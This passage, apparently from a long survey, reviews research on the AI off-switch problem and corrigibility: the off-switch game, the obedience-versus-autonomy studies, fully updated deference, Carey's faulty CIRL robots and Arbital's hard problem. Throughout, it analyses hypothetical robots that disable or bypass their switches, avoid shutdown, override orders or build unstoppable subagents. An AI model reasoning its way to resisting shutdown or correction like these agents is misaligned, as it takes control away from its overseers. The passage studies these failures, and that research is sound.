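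Armstrong's method and MIRI's *Corrigibility* had aimed to make a robot indifferent by making shutdown and continued operation worth the same to it. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell objected that such a robot has no incentive to preserve its off switch, a problem that Soares and colleagues had already found themselves. He proposed instead a robot that values a shutdown differently when a human chooses it.

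Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted the paper in November 2016. They took it to an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, and then to the main track of IJCAI. By the IJCAI version, the meaning of "corrigible" had narrowed to describe agents that allow themselves to be switched off, without the honesty and repairs included in the criteria quoted in the talk. The need to pass peer review may have influenced how the group presented its work. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that part of the motivation for CIRL, the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to machines, could not have got through peer review in 2015.

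Russell (2017) stated the new idea most simply in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. To keep a robot from disabling its off switch, designers should have it pursue what the human wants while remaining uncertain what that is, instead of giving it a fixed objective.

### The robot's three choices

In the off-switch game, the robot has a plan but does not know the plan's utility to the human, U. The robot moves first and has three choices:

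- Act. It carries out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Defer. It tells the human about the plan and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, for a result worth U, or switches it off, for a result worth 0.

The human knows U, but cannot write down the utility function behind it. A rational human lets the plan go ahead if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so deferring always brings the larger of U and 0. If the robot does not defer, it has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Its gain from deferring is therefore:

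Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in their Theorem 1 that the gain is never negative. Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. They also proved that the gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The information here is the human's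 decision, which reveals whether U is positive.

This gives the robot motives that an indifferent agent lacks. If its switch broke, the robot would give up as much as 4 units of utility to have it repaired, because without the switch it could get only 2. It would also be worse off if it misled the human about the plan, since a misinformed human makes worse decisions. The game does not include repairs or deception, but Carey and Everitt concluded that CIRL satisfies all of MIRI's criteria in some toy problems.

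The result depends on a connection between the human's decision and U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan, deferring would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would act instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered MIRI's shutdown problem essentially equivalent to this case. That is fair to MIRI's mathematics, in which a press has a known probability after each action and reveals nothing about the agent's goal. But the programmers in MIRI's problem had a button because they did not trust the goal, and the model could not represent that distrust. Russell and LaVictoire had suggested in their grant proposal that an agent could treat a press as evidence of a mistake, and the off-switch game is a minimal model of this idea.

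A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, because it gets 10 either way, and it loses if the human might wrongly stop the plan. By Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty about U only if the human is rational. But even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might need an off switch, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained in a footnote, the human might know some fact about the world that makes the plan disastrous.

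### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. If the robot expects a higher error rate, it does better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch.

People would sometimes want a robot that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They thought a responsible designer would not let the toddler switch the car off, because the car's objective is clear and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly.

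In their own model of mistakes, people err more often when less is at stake. The probability that the human lets the plan go ahead is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic the human is. If β is 10, the human approves a plan worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and a plan worth 1 about 52 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, the human becomes perfectly rational.

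Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their Theorem 2 gives the gain from deferring as:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which shows how much more likely the human is to approve the plan if it is slightly better. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The term with Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if corrections were random, and the term with σ² is what it gains because they are not random. If the human were, on average, more likely to stop better plans, the slope would be negative and the robot would never defer.

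For a plan with an average value of 2, the formula gives these gains:

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Rational human | Erratic human (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Both robots defer to the rational human, though the more confident robot gains little by it. Only the more uncertain robot also defers to the less rational human. The less reliable the human, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it will leave its off switch enabled.

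### How uncertain should a robot be?

Designers might therefore want to make robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of this by modeling a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot gets a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

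The robot's incentive to defer grew with its uncertainty, but the robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more plans to choose from. The customer can use the off switch to block a bad plan but not to get a better one, so a robot that ignores good evidence will often propose something useless and leave the customer with nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

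The proofs assumed that the designer could get the robot's uncertainty right. Critics soon argued that a robot could start with the wrong beliefs or learn so much that it stopped deferring. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a related limitation, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in the game. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

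The game also consists of a single decision, includes no penalty for using the human's time, and assumes that the human knows what the robot's plan would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed uncertainty about the robot's plans as a complication for future work, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) later extended the model in that direction.

### Obedience against autonomy

*The Off-Switch Game* takes the robot's uncertainty about people's preferences as given. In practice, a robot would have to learn those preferences from people's behaviour, and its uncertainty would change as it learned. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how this learning affects whether the robot follows orders. They began with the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should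 not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

In their model, the human orders one of several actions in every round, and the robot carries out either that action or another. Each action has a set of features, such as the speed and comfort of a route, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights. The human usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and mistakes that would lose more reward are less likely. Each round is independent of the others, so the robot has nothing to gain by experimenting.

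Milli and colleagues compared a blindly obedient robot with robots that estimate the weights from the orders so far and choose the action that scores highest. They used two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- Autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot gets, on average, than it would by following the order.

A robot gets the same reward as an obedient one whenever it obeys, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot averages over all the reward weights that might be right, given the orders so far, and on average never does worse than a blindly obedient one. It is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot whose estimate of the weights becomes accurate will eventually follow only those orders that are the best choice.

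These theorems assume that the robot has the right model of the human. If it does, disobedience benefits the human. But the human can no longer rely on the robot to obey an order that conflicts with its judgement, and correction matters most when that judgement is wrong.

Milli and colleagues wanted robots to err on the side of obedience, at least early on, and found that whether they do depends on how they estimate the human's preferences. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the reward weights that make the human's orders most probable, without any prior view of which weights are plausible. With a generous limit on the size of the weights, it follows the human's first order if any weights would make that order the best choice. The best possible robot has a prior view, so it may reject the same order as a probable mistake.

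Maximum likelihood also helps when the robot misjudges how error-prone the human is. The mistake scales all its weight estimates by the same factor, so the same action still ranks highest. The robot that would be best with a correct model does not have this protection. Milli and colleagues concluded that a supposedly worse method might be safer when the model could be wrong.

They tested these ideas in simulations without human participants. They drew random weights for ten features in each episode, and new features for ten possible actions in each round. They set the human's β to 2 except when varying it. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more than an obedient one and approached the largest possible advantage, while its obedience fell. With a more error-prone human, the robot learned more slowly because the orders were noisier evidence, but its eventual advantage was larger.

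### When the robot's model lacks something

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a model with the wrong number of features. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it was with the right model, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When the model lacked features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than if it had always followed orders.

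Suppose, for example, that a car's model includes the speed of each route but not the scenery, and its owner orders a pretty route of medium speed. If only speed matters, either the fastest or the slowest route must be best. No preference about speed explains the order, so the car treats it as a mistake and takes another route. A car whose model included more features could find an explanation, even if it was the wrong one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

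They also proposed a test for missing features, based on the maximum-likelihood robot's treatment of a first order:

1. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, whatever they are. In the simulations it obeyed ten.
2. For each of these orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts to use its own judgement. If not, it concludes that its model probably lacks something and remains obedient.

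In the simulations, robots that lacked features did better with this test than without it, and the other robots did equally well either way. But the test detects only orders that the robot's model cannot explain. With ten possible actions, nine features are normally enough to explain any single order, so a robot that lacked one feature out of ten would pass. It could then overrule the human because of the missing feature.

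Milli and colleagues concluded that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders. They thought it critical that, in the meantime, robots err on the side of obedience and be able to cope with a wrong model.

### Any belief and any kind of mistake

In June 2017, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, including Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, generalised the off-switch game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They thought the original paper's normally distributed beliefs and formula for human mistakes were often unrealistic. They also noted that game theory assumes rational players, whereas the human in the original paper was prone to error.

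They modeled human error by treating the human as a rational player with a randomly chosen utility function. The human pursues their true utility with some probability and its exact opposite otherwise. Because the human has only two options, pursuing the opposite utility means choosing the wrong one. The model can therefore represent any pattern of mistakes, including one where people misjudge bad plans more often than good ones.

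Wängberg and colleagues proved that the robot's decision depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Deferring is worth the sum of two products:

- P(good) × P(human approves, if good) × average value if good
- P(bad) × P(human approves, if bad) × average value if bad

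With the plan from the earlier example, acting is worth 2, and different humans make deferring worth different amounts:

| Human | Value of deferring | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 6 | Defers |
| Approves all good plans and half of the bad ones | 4 | Defers |
| Approves everything | 2 | Is indifferent |
| Stops all bad plans and half of the good ones | 3 | Defers |
| Stops all bad plans and three quarters of the good ones | 1.5 | Acts without asking |

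A human who approves everything adds nothing to the robot's judgement, so the robot has no reason to keep the switch. The human in the last row never lets a harmful plan through, but the robot still bypasses them because they stop too many good plans. A human who pressed the switch at the slightest doubt would therefore weaken the robot's incentive to leave it working.

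## Does uncertainty about human values secure obedience to shutdown?

In the off-switch game, the robot leaves its switch alone because it expects to learn something about what the human wants from the human's decision. This is a reason to obey only if the robot knows how to interpret that decision. Objections to relying on this reason predate the game, and most concern a robot that is wrong about how to learn what people want.

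### A mistake in what the agent is trying to learn

Soares and colleagues raised the first objection in 2015. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and let it learn what satisfies them. The programmers expect to stay in control by telling the agent they are dissatisfied whenever it does something alarming. The agent will want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it has no doubt that internal satisfaction is the goal. If the programmers try to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it will resist, because a shutdown would lower the satisfaction it is trying to maximise.

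Soares and colleagues called this example overly simplistic and proved nothing about it, but it does identify a real gap. Evidence can change the agent's beliefs only about questions that its designers left open, and the programmers may need to correct something that the designers treated as settled.

Taylor and colleagues returned to the problem in MIRI's 2016 agenda, after Russell's group had published its first paper on CIRL. They granted that a system might be very careful with its operators if it believed that only the operators knew the right objective. This caution could counteract the usual incentives to resist, but would not remove them. If the designers had set up the learning slightly wrong, the system might become confident that people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, which would give it a strong incentive to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates.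 Such a system could accept correction while it was still unsure and resist later.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into a more general argument on Arbital, in an article on *updated deference* that describes the state of the problem as of 2017. Yudkowsky began with the case for deference. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three goals is the right one, with equal probability, and that people know which. Suppose also that:

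- the best outcome for each goal is worth 10 if that goal is right and 0 otherwise;
- a compromise between the goals is worth 4 whichever is right;
- people would achieve 6 on their own after shutting the agent down;
- studying people until it knows the right goal would cost the agent 1.

| Policy | Value the agent expects |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the goals at once | 3.3 |
| Compromise between all three | 4 |
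| Accept shutdown and leave the work to people | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people, then pursue the right goal | 9 |

If the agent can choose only among the first three policies, it accepts shutdown, even though it thinks it is much better than people at achieving any particular goal. Adding the fourth policy changes its choice, because the agent needs people only as a source of information and has no further reason to defer to them once it has "fully updated" on what they can teach it. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown from the start.

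If one of the three goals is right, people benefit when the agent resists shutdown, because they get 9 instead of 6. The danger is that all three may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans point out that shutting it down would at least let them get the colour right. The AI asks them what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills them and makes red paperclips.

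The incentive to defer can also disappear gradually. Suppose a household robot is considering putting an opiate in its owner's tea. The plan is worth −10 to the owner, but the robot initially assigns a 60 per cent probability to its being worth +10 and 40 per cent to its being worth −10. It has seen the owner smile after taking a prescribed painkiller, and it wrongly assumes that each smile is twice as likely if the plan is good. It also knows that the owner makes the wrong decision about the off switch 5 per cent of the time.

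| Smiles seen | Confidence that the plan is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 86% | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 96% | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 99.5% | 9.9 | 9.4 |

After four smiles, the robot bypasses the switch and the owner loses 10. If the robot had deferred, the owner would have stopped the plan 95 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.5.

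The robot stops deferring once it is more than 95 per cent confident that its plan is good, and beyond that point an order to stop would no longer change its mind. It considers such an order 19 times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good. At 95 per cent confidence, the odds that the plan is good are 19 to 1, so the order would make them even. Above that, the robot would conclude that the owner had probably made a mistake. If the owner never made mistakes, deferring would never be worse than acting, but after seven smiles it would be only 0.05 better. The robot would then act without asking if asking reduced the value of the outcome by more than that.

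### Attempts to keep the agent uncertain

One possible remedy is to make the agent believe that it cannot learn the right goal by watching people. Yudkowsky pointed out that this undermines the agent's reason for deferring. If people's behaviour has nothing to do with the right goal, the agent has no reason to think they would pursue it after a shutdown, and if their behaviour serves all the possible goals fairly well, the agent can probably find a way to serve them all better than they do.

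Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not secure obedience either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that an agent which cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain that the function was the average of all the possibilities. They took this as a reason to make the robot treat the off switch as a source of evidence. Yudkowsky applied the same fact to an agent that has already collected all the evidence it can get, which may still be uncertain but acts as if its goal were fixed.

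The agent would also resist a change to the rule by which it learns, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists a new goal. This generalizes the 2015 objection. Designers need to be able to correct the agent because they do not know a rule that would reliably lead it to the right values.

Yudkowsky wanted an agent that would take a shutdown attempt as evidence that its own conclusions would be wrong, even after it had taken the attempt into account. An ordinary agent updates on any evidence and then trusts the result. Yudkowsky thought "Death in Damascus", a puzzle from decision theory, might help. In the puzzle, someone must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has said that whichever city they choose will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, but Yudkowsky did not know whether any of them could be adapted for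 corrigibility.

### Carey's faulty robots

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, used a series of small games to illustrate the worry about faulty learning. Carey kept the assumption that the robot tries to serve the human but dropped the assumption that it has the right formula for the human's reward.

The formula contains a number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is known only to the human. At every step the human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The robot has the correct prior for θ and assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time. The robot's formula is correct in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent the formula has a sign error, which the robot does not consider possible.

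In the first game there is no off switch. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, but a faulty robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. This happens in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases cannot make up for this, and the human loses on average.

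Carey then added a shutdown worth 0 to the human. These are the results when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, along with the human's prospects over all cases:

| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Human's average result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| A hard-coded rule makes it obey | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple policy |
| Hard-coded rule, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids the switch | Negative |
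| Hard-coded rule and a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot with the correct formula | 0 |
| Hard-coded rule and compensation for shutting down, when avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple policy |
| Hard-coded rule and compensation for shutting down, when avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The simple policy is to recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Correct robots then score 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

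The compensation in the last two rows is a basic version of Armstrong's utility indifference, and it has the familiar weakness of failing if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding the switch. Carey thought such a gain was as realistic as a small cost. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent and have it obey the human whenever two options are equally good. But it would then obey in every situation where it could be shut down, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

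In its announcement, MIRI described the paper as presenting four scenarios that violate the four conditions for corrigibility. Depending on the game, a faulty robot refuses to shut down, avoids the switch, or seeks a shutdown for the reward. Carey also interpreted the switch-avoidance games as cases where a robot removes its own ability to shut down or builds a subagent that can't shut down.

The theorems from Russell's group do not rule this out, because they assume the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct given the evidence. Carey wrote that a wrong prior would cause the same problems if the games were changed trivially, and that a badly chosen discount rate could cause related ones.

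A robot with a wrong model of the available actions can also pass the test that Carey took from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which a robot obeys for a while and then checks whether its model explains the orders. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, so its model appears perfect. After the test, it performs the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was to shut down, it never shuts down.

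Carey recommended a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that engineers could verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The module would need to override the robot's actions, and the robot would need to have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but did not construct one. These incentive requirements largely restate the shutdown problem that MIRI had failed to solve. Carey, by then at the AI research organisation Ought, published a version of the paper at the AIES conference (Carey, 2018).

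The games prove that these failures are possible, but not that they are likely. Carey chose payoffs that let one case in twenty outweigh all the others, and the faulty robot assigns zero probability to having the wrong formula. But people want an off switch mainly for rare and serious failures, so a guarantee that excludes programming errors doesn't cover many of the failures the switch is meant for.

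### Russell's replies

In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), a post about the assumptions behind the off-switch theorem, Gleave wrote that the Berkeley researchers had not claimed to solve Carey's version of the problem. Gleave added that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others.

Russell answered Yudkowsky more directly in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He first replied that the argument assumes an AI with absolutely certain and absolutely wrong beliefs. The paperclip AI, for instance, would need a prior that gave zero probability to every future without paperclips. He argued that a sensible design would start with a weak prior and learn gradually, acting cautiously, asking permission and observing more in the meantime.

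Some arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the household robot assigns the true hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million, and an order to stop is 19 times as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. Five independent orders would multiply the hypothesis's odds by about 2.5 million, making it more likely than not. If the prior probability were zero, no number of orders would be enough.

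But a wide prior over values is not enough, because the robot must also be right about how people's behaviour depends on their values. In another of Gleave's examples, an AI is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the AI decides that the user is biased against admitting to plain tastes. If it attributes every protest to the same bias, it learns no more from repeated protests than from the first.

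Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence. This can happen well before it is certain, such as when further observation would take more resources than it is worth. He expected that by then, any learning rule people know how to state would have led the AI to an average goal far from true human values.

Russell's second reply was that "keep observing" is an action in the off-switch game. Unless the AI is sure the human will allow it to keep observing, it should announce that plan and let the human switch it off. If the observation is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with letting the AI continue.

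This is correct for a robot with an accurate model and a human who decides rationally. Such a human would consider the value of further observation before ordering a shutdown, so the order would show that more observation was not worthwhile. In the earlier example with three goals, however, the agent is sure that observation is worth 9 and shutdown only 6, whichever goal is right, so it can explain an order to shut down only as a mistake. The human may have given the order because all three goals are wrong, but the agent has no way to represent that possibility.

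Russell also argued that a small error might be tolerable. If an AI's goal left people with 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Russell measured the error by the value people end up with, so this conclusion doesn't assure a designer that a small mistake in the code would be tolerable. A goal that leaves out one thing people need may look almost right, yet an AI that maximises it could sacrifice that thing completely.

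Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so having machines learn values is progress. But he distinguished a "Sovereign", an AI that people can safely leave in charge because its values are right, from a corrigible AI. A perfect learning rule would produce a Sovereign, which still would not let people edit the rule, even to add a line of code its designers had left out. The blog post concluded that the disagreement seemed to depend on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected.

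### Should a robot that knows better stop deferring?

Someone who defends basing a robot's deference on its uncertainty about human values can accept that the robot will eventually stop deferring and say that it should, just as a self-driving car should not defer to the toddler riding in it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2025), considers this reply, which a referee raised. In Neth's example, a robot assistant, Rob, can book a hotel for a user, Alice, or ask her first. Rob assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 that the booking could have for Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average.

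If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking when e is more than about 1.2 per cent. If e is 2 per cent, for example, asking is worth slightly less than 40. Rob would still accept a free answer from Alice if it could ignore it, but it would book even if she said no. The theorem that free information never hurts therefore does not guarantee obedience, because an agent that defers also gives up the option of acting against the answer.

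Once people can send misleading signals, whether Rob lets itself be switched off depends on its prior. Its behaviour is reasonable if that prior is reasonable. But Neth objected that designers turned to uncertain robots because they could not write down people's preferences correctly, and that writing a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

Neth also questioned whether future agents would always choose to learn. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and agents that follow them may avoid evidence because it could mislead them. An agent may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable and physical machines can malfunction. These points limit the theorem's scope, but they do not show that most AI systems would refuse to defer.

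Even a robot with the right model of the human can be impossible to correct in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a human and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Only the human knows which shape is wanted. At one point, a human who wants the first shape must put the next block at the side, while one who wants the second, an L, can put it at the side or on top.

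Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.3. The human puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone working alone would always do this when building the first shape and half the time when building the L. Its probability for the first shape rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, so it still finishes the L. It also finishes the L if the human puts the block on top. Whenever the robot initially gives the L a probability above two thirds, the human cannot prevent the mistake.

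The prior in this example does not rule out the truth, so it meets Russell's condition, but the structure is complete before the robot has learned enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the human's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the L and knew that the robot was watching would put the block on top, so the robot can take a block at the side as evidence for the first shape. They proved that, for one class of games, this makes the robot correctable in a single step. In that class, how the robot interprets people matters as much as how uncertain it is.

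### Longer games and private information

Freedman and Gleave relaxed three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational and that feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the human rejects the robot's first plan by ordering it to shut down. The robot has a second plan with an even chance of being worth 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. Staying on to propose it is worth 49.5 on average, so the robot ignores the order. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this, because a shutdown order then means that no other plan is worth trying.

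To reduce human mistakes, the robot could ask only about small, simple actions. But an assistant that requests approval before picking up each mug is useless, and because asking takes time, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave pointed out that most of their disobedient robots waited for more information instead of carrying out a plan the human had rejected, and they suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter doubted that CIRL was close to corrigible in the sense that matters, because it lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective but not the way it forms those beliefs.

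*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by researchers at Russell's own centre, keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each side know things that the other does not. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting files from a human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

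| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell which type of code the AI has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the human agrees. The average result over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI has the right goal and is helping a rational human, but under the best policy it still bypasses the switch half the time.

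*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also proves that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything the AI knows, or if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. Otherwise, the AI can defer less when the human has more information, when the AI has less, or when the two can exchange short messages. Giving either side more information never lowers the value they can achieve together, so a designer who looked only at results might not notice that the human had lost control.

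Bypassing the switch benefits the human in this game, whereas in Carey's it causes the loss. An operator who sees a robot bypass its switch may be unable to tell whether this will help or harm, which is a reason to want a switch that works even when the robot calculates that it should ignore it. Nayebi takes this approach by ranking deference, access to the switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, this does not require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. Designers still have to specify the higher-ranked terms correctly.

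The objections do not refute the original theorem, since each changes one of its assumptions. They show that uncertainty is not enough. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept corrections it can learn from, but when the way it learns is faulty, the same calculation can lead it to dismiss a correction as a human mistake. This does not mean that designers should make robots certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot must have some uncertainty if it is to leave its switch enabled.

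## What did the Arbital pages call the hard problem of corrigibility?

On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the hard problem of corrigibility as building an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished machine that may contain mistakes and that people should be free to correct. Researchers had been trying to remove a machine's reasons to resist correction one at a time, and Yudkowsky thought a single simple principle might deal with all of them. In 2017 Paul Christiano argued that an agent could become corrigible by learning what its overseer would approve of, without anyone writing down such a principle.

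### An encyclopedia that outlived its project

Arbital was Yudkowsky's idea, and its builders hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia. They wanted it to host intuitive explanations of mathematics and, later, structured debates. Arbital's developer reported in *What's up with Arbital?* that neither had worked. Too few people would spend the time to write good explanations, and the team disagreed about how to approach debates. But Yudkowsky was still writing about AI alignment on the site and relied heavily on its features.

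Arbital ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on subjects related to alignment. His overview page, *AI alignment*, dates from March 2015, and he last updated it in January 2017. He was still editing the pages on shutdown and interruptibility in mid-February 2017.

In February 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, a discussion forum. GreaterWrong, a mirror site, has had a copy for much longer. The LessWrong team included the page on the hard problem in its top tier of recommended reading from Arbital.

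### One principle instead of many patches

MIRI's earlier methods each addressed a particular incentive and left gaps. Utility indifference gave an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Penalizing a plan gave the agent an incentive to look for the most similar plan that its designers had forgotten to forbid, which Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that would regard its own design as incomplete and welcome outside attempts to correct it, instead of looking for such gaps. If its calculations gave some action an extremely high value, it would suspect the calculations and consult its programmers. Even after predicting how they would correct it, it would allow that the prediction might be wrong.

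Suppose a warehouse robot usually does jobs worth about 10 and calculates that rewiring the building would be worth 10,000. A maximiser would start rewiring immediately. The agent Yudkowsky had in mind would treat the surprising number as a possible sign of a fault and show its operators the plan.

According to Arbital's *Corrigibility* page, the agent should simply let its programmers change it. It shouldn't take them apart to extract everything they know, work out how they would ideally correct it and then make that correction itself, or steer them towards a correction it considers better. Even if a corrigible robot were 99 per cent sure that its operators would replace its route planner, it would leave the replacement to them, because it calculated that figure with the same machinery they may need to fix.

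Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude, because an agent that is only unsure of its goal stops deferring once it has learned everything its programmers can teach it. Adding the hypothesis "my formula is wrong" does not obviously help. To use that hypothesis, the agent needs a rule for how much each action is worth if the formula is wrong, and that rule could be wrong too.

Yudkowsky compared the missing attitude to humility or philosophical uncertainty, and said it was hard to formalise. A commenter suggested an alternative within ordinary probability, in which the agent would assume from the start that the right utility function probably favours only a small set of outcomes and assigns minus a billion to all others. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of being worth minus a billion, its average value is about minus 990 million, so the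 agent would rather do nothing. The commenter wondered whether the agent might still dismantle a programmer to get information, and whether it would be limited to very small steps. It probably would be limited in this way, and its caution would depend on probabilities that its designers had to get right.

### Why there might be a simple core

Human values are complicated, so a full description of them would be long. Yudkowsky thought that corrigibility might not depend on their details. Aliens with quite different values who built an AI would also want it to let them fix the mistakes they had made. An AI that built another AI would want the same. What these makers all want might be simple enough to state, or at least to teach.

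The page turns this into a thought experiment for the AI itself:

1. The AI imagines building a second AI while being prone to various kinds of error.
2. For each error, it asks how it would want the second AI to behave.
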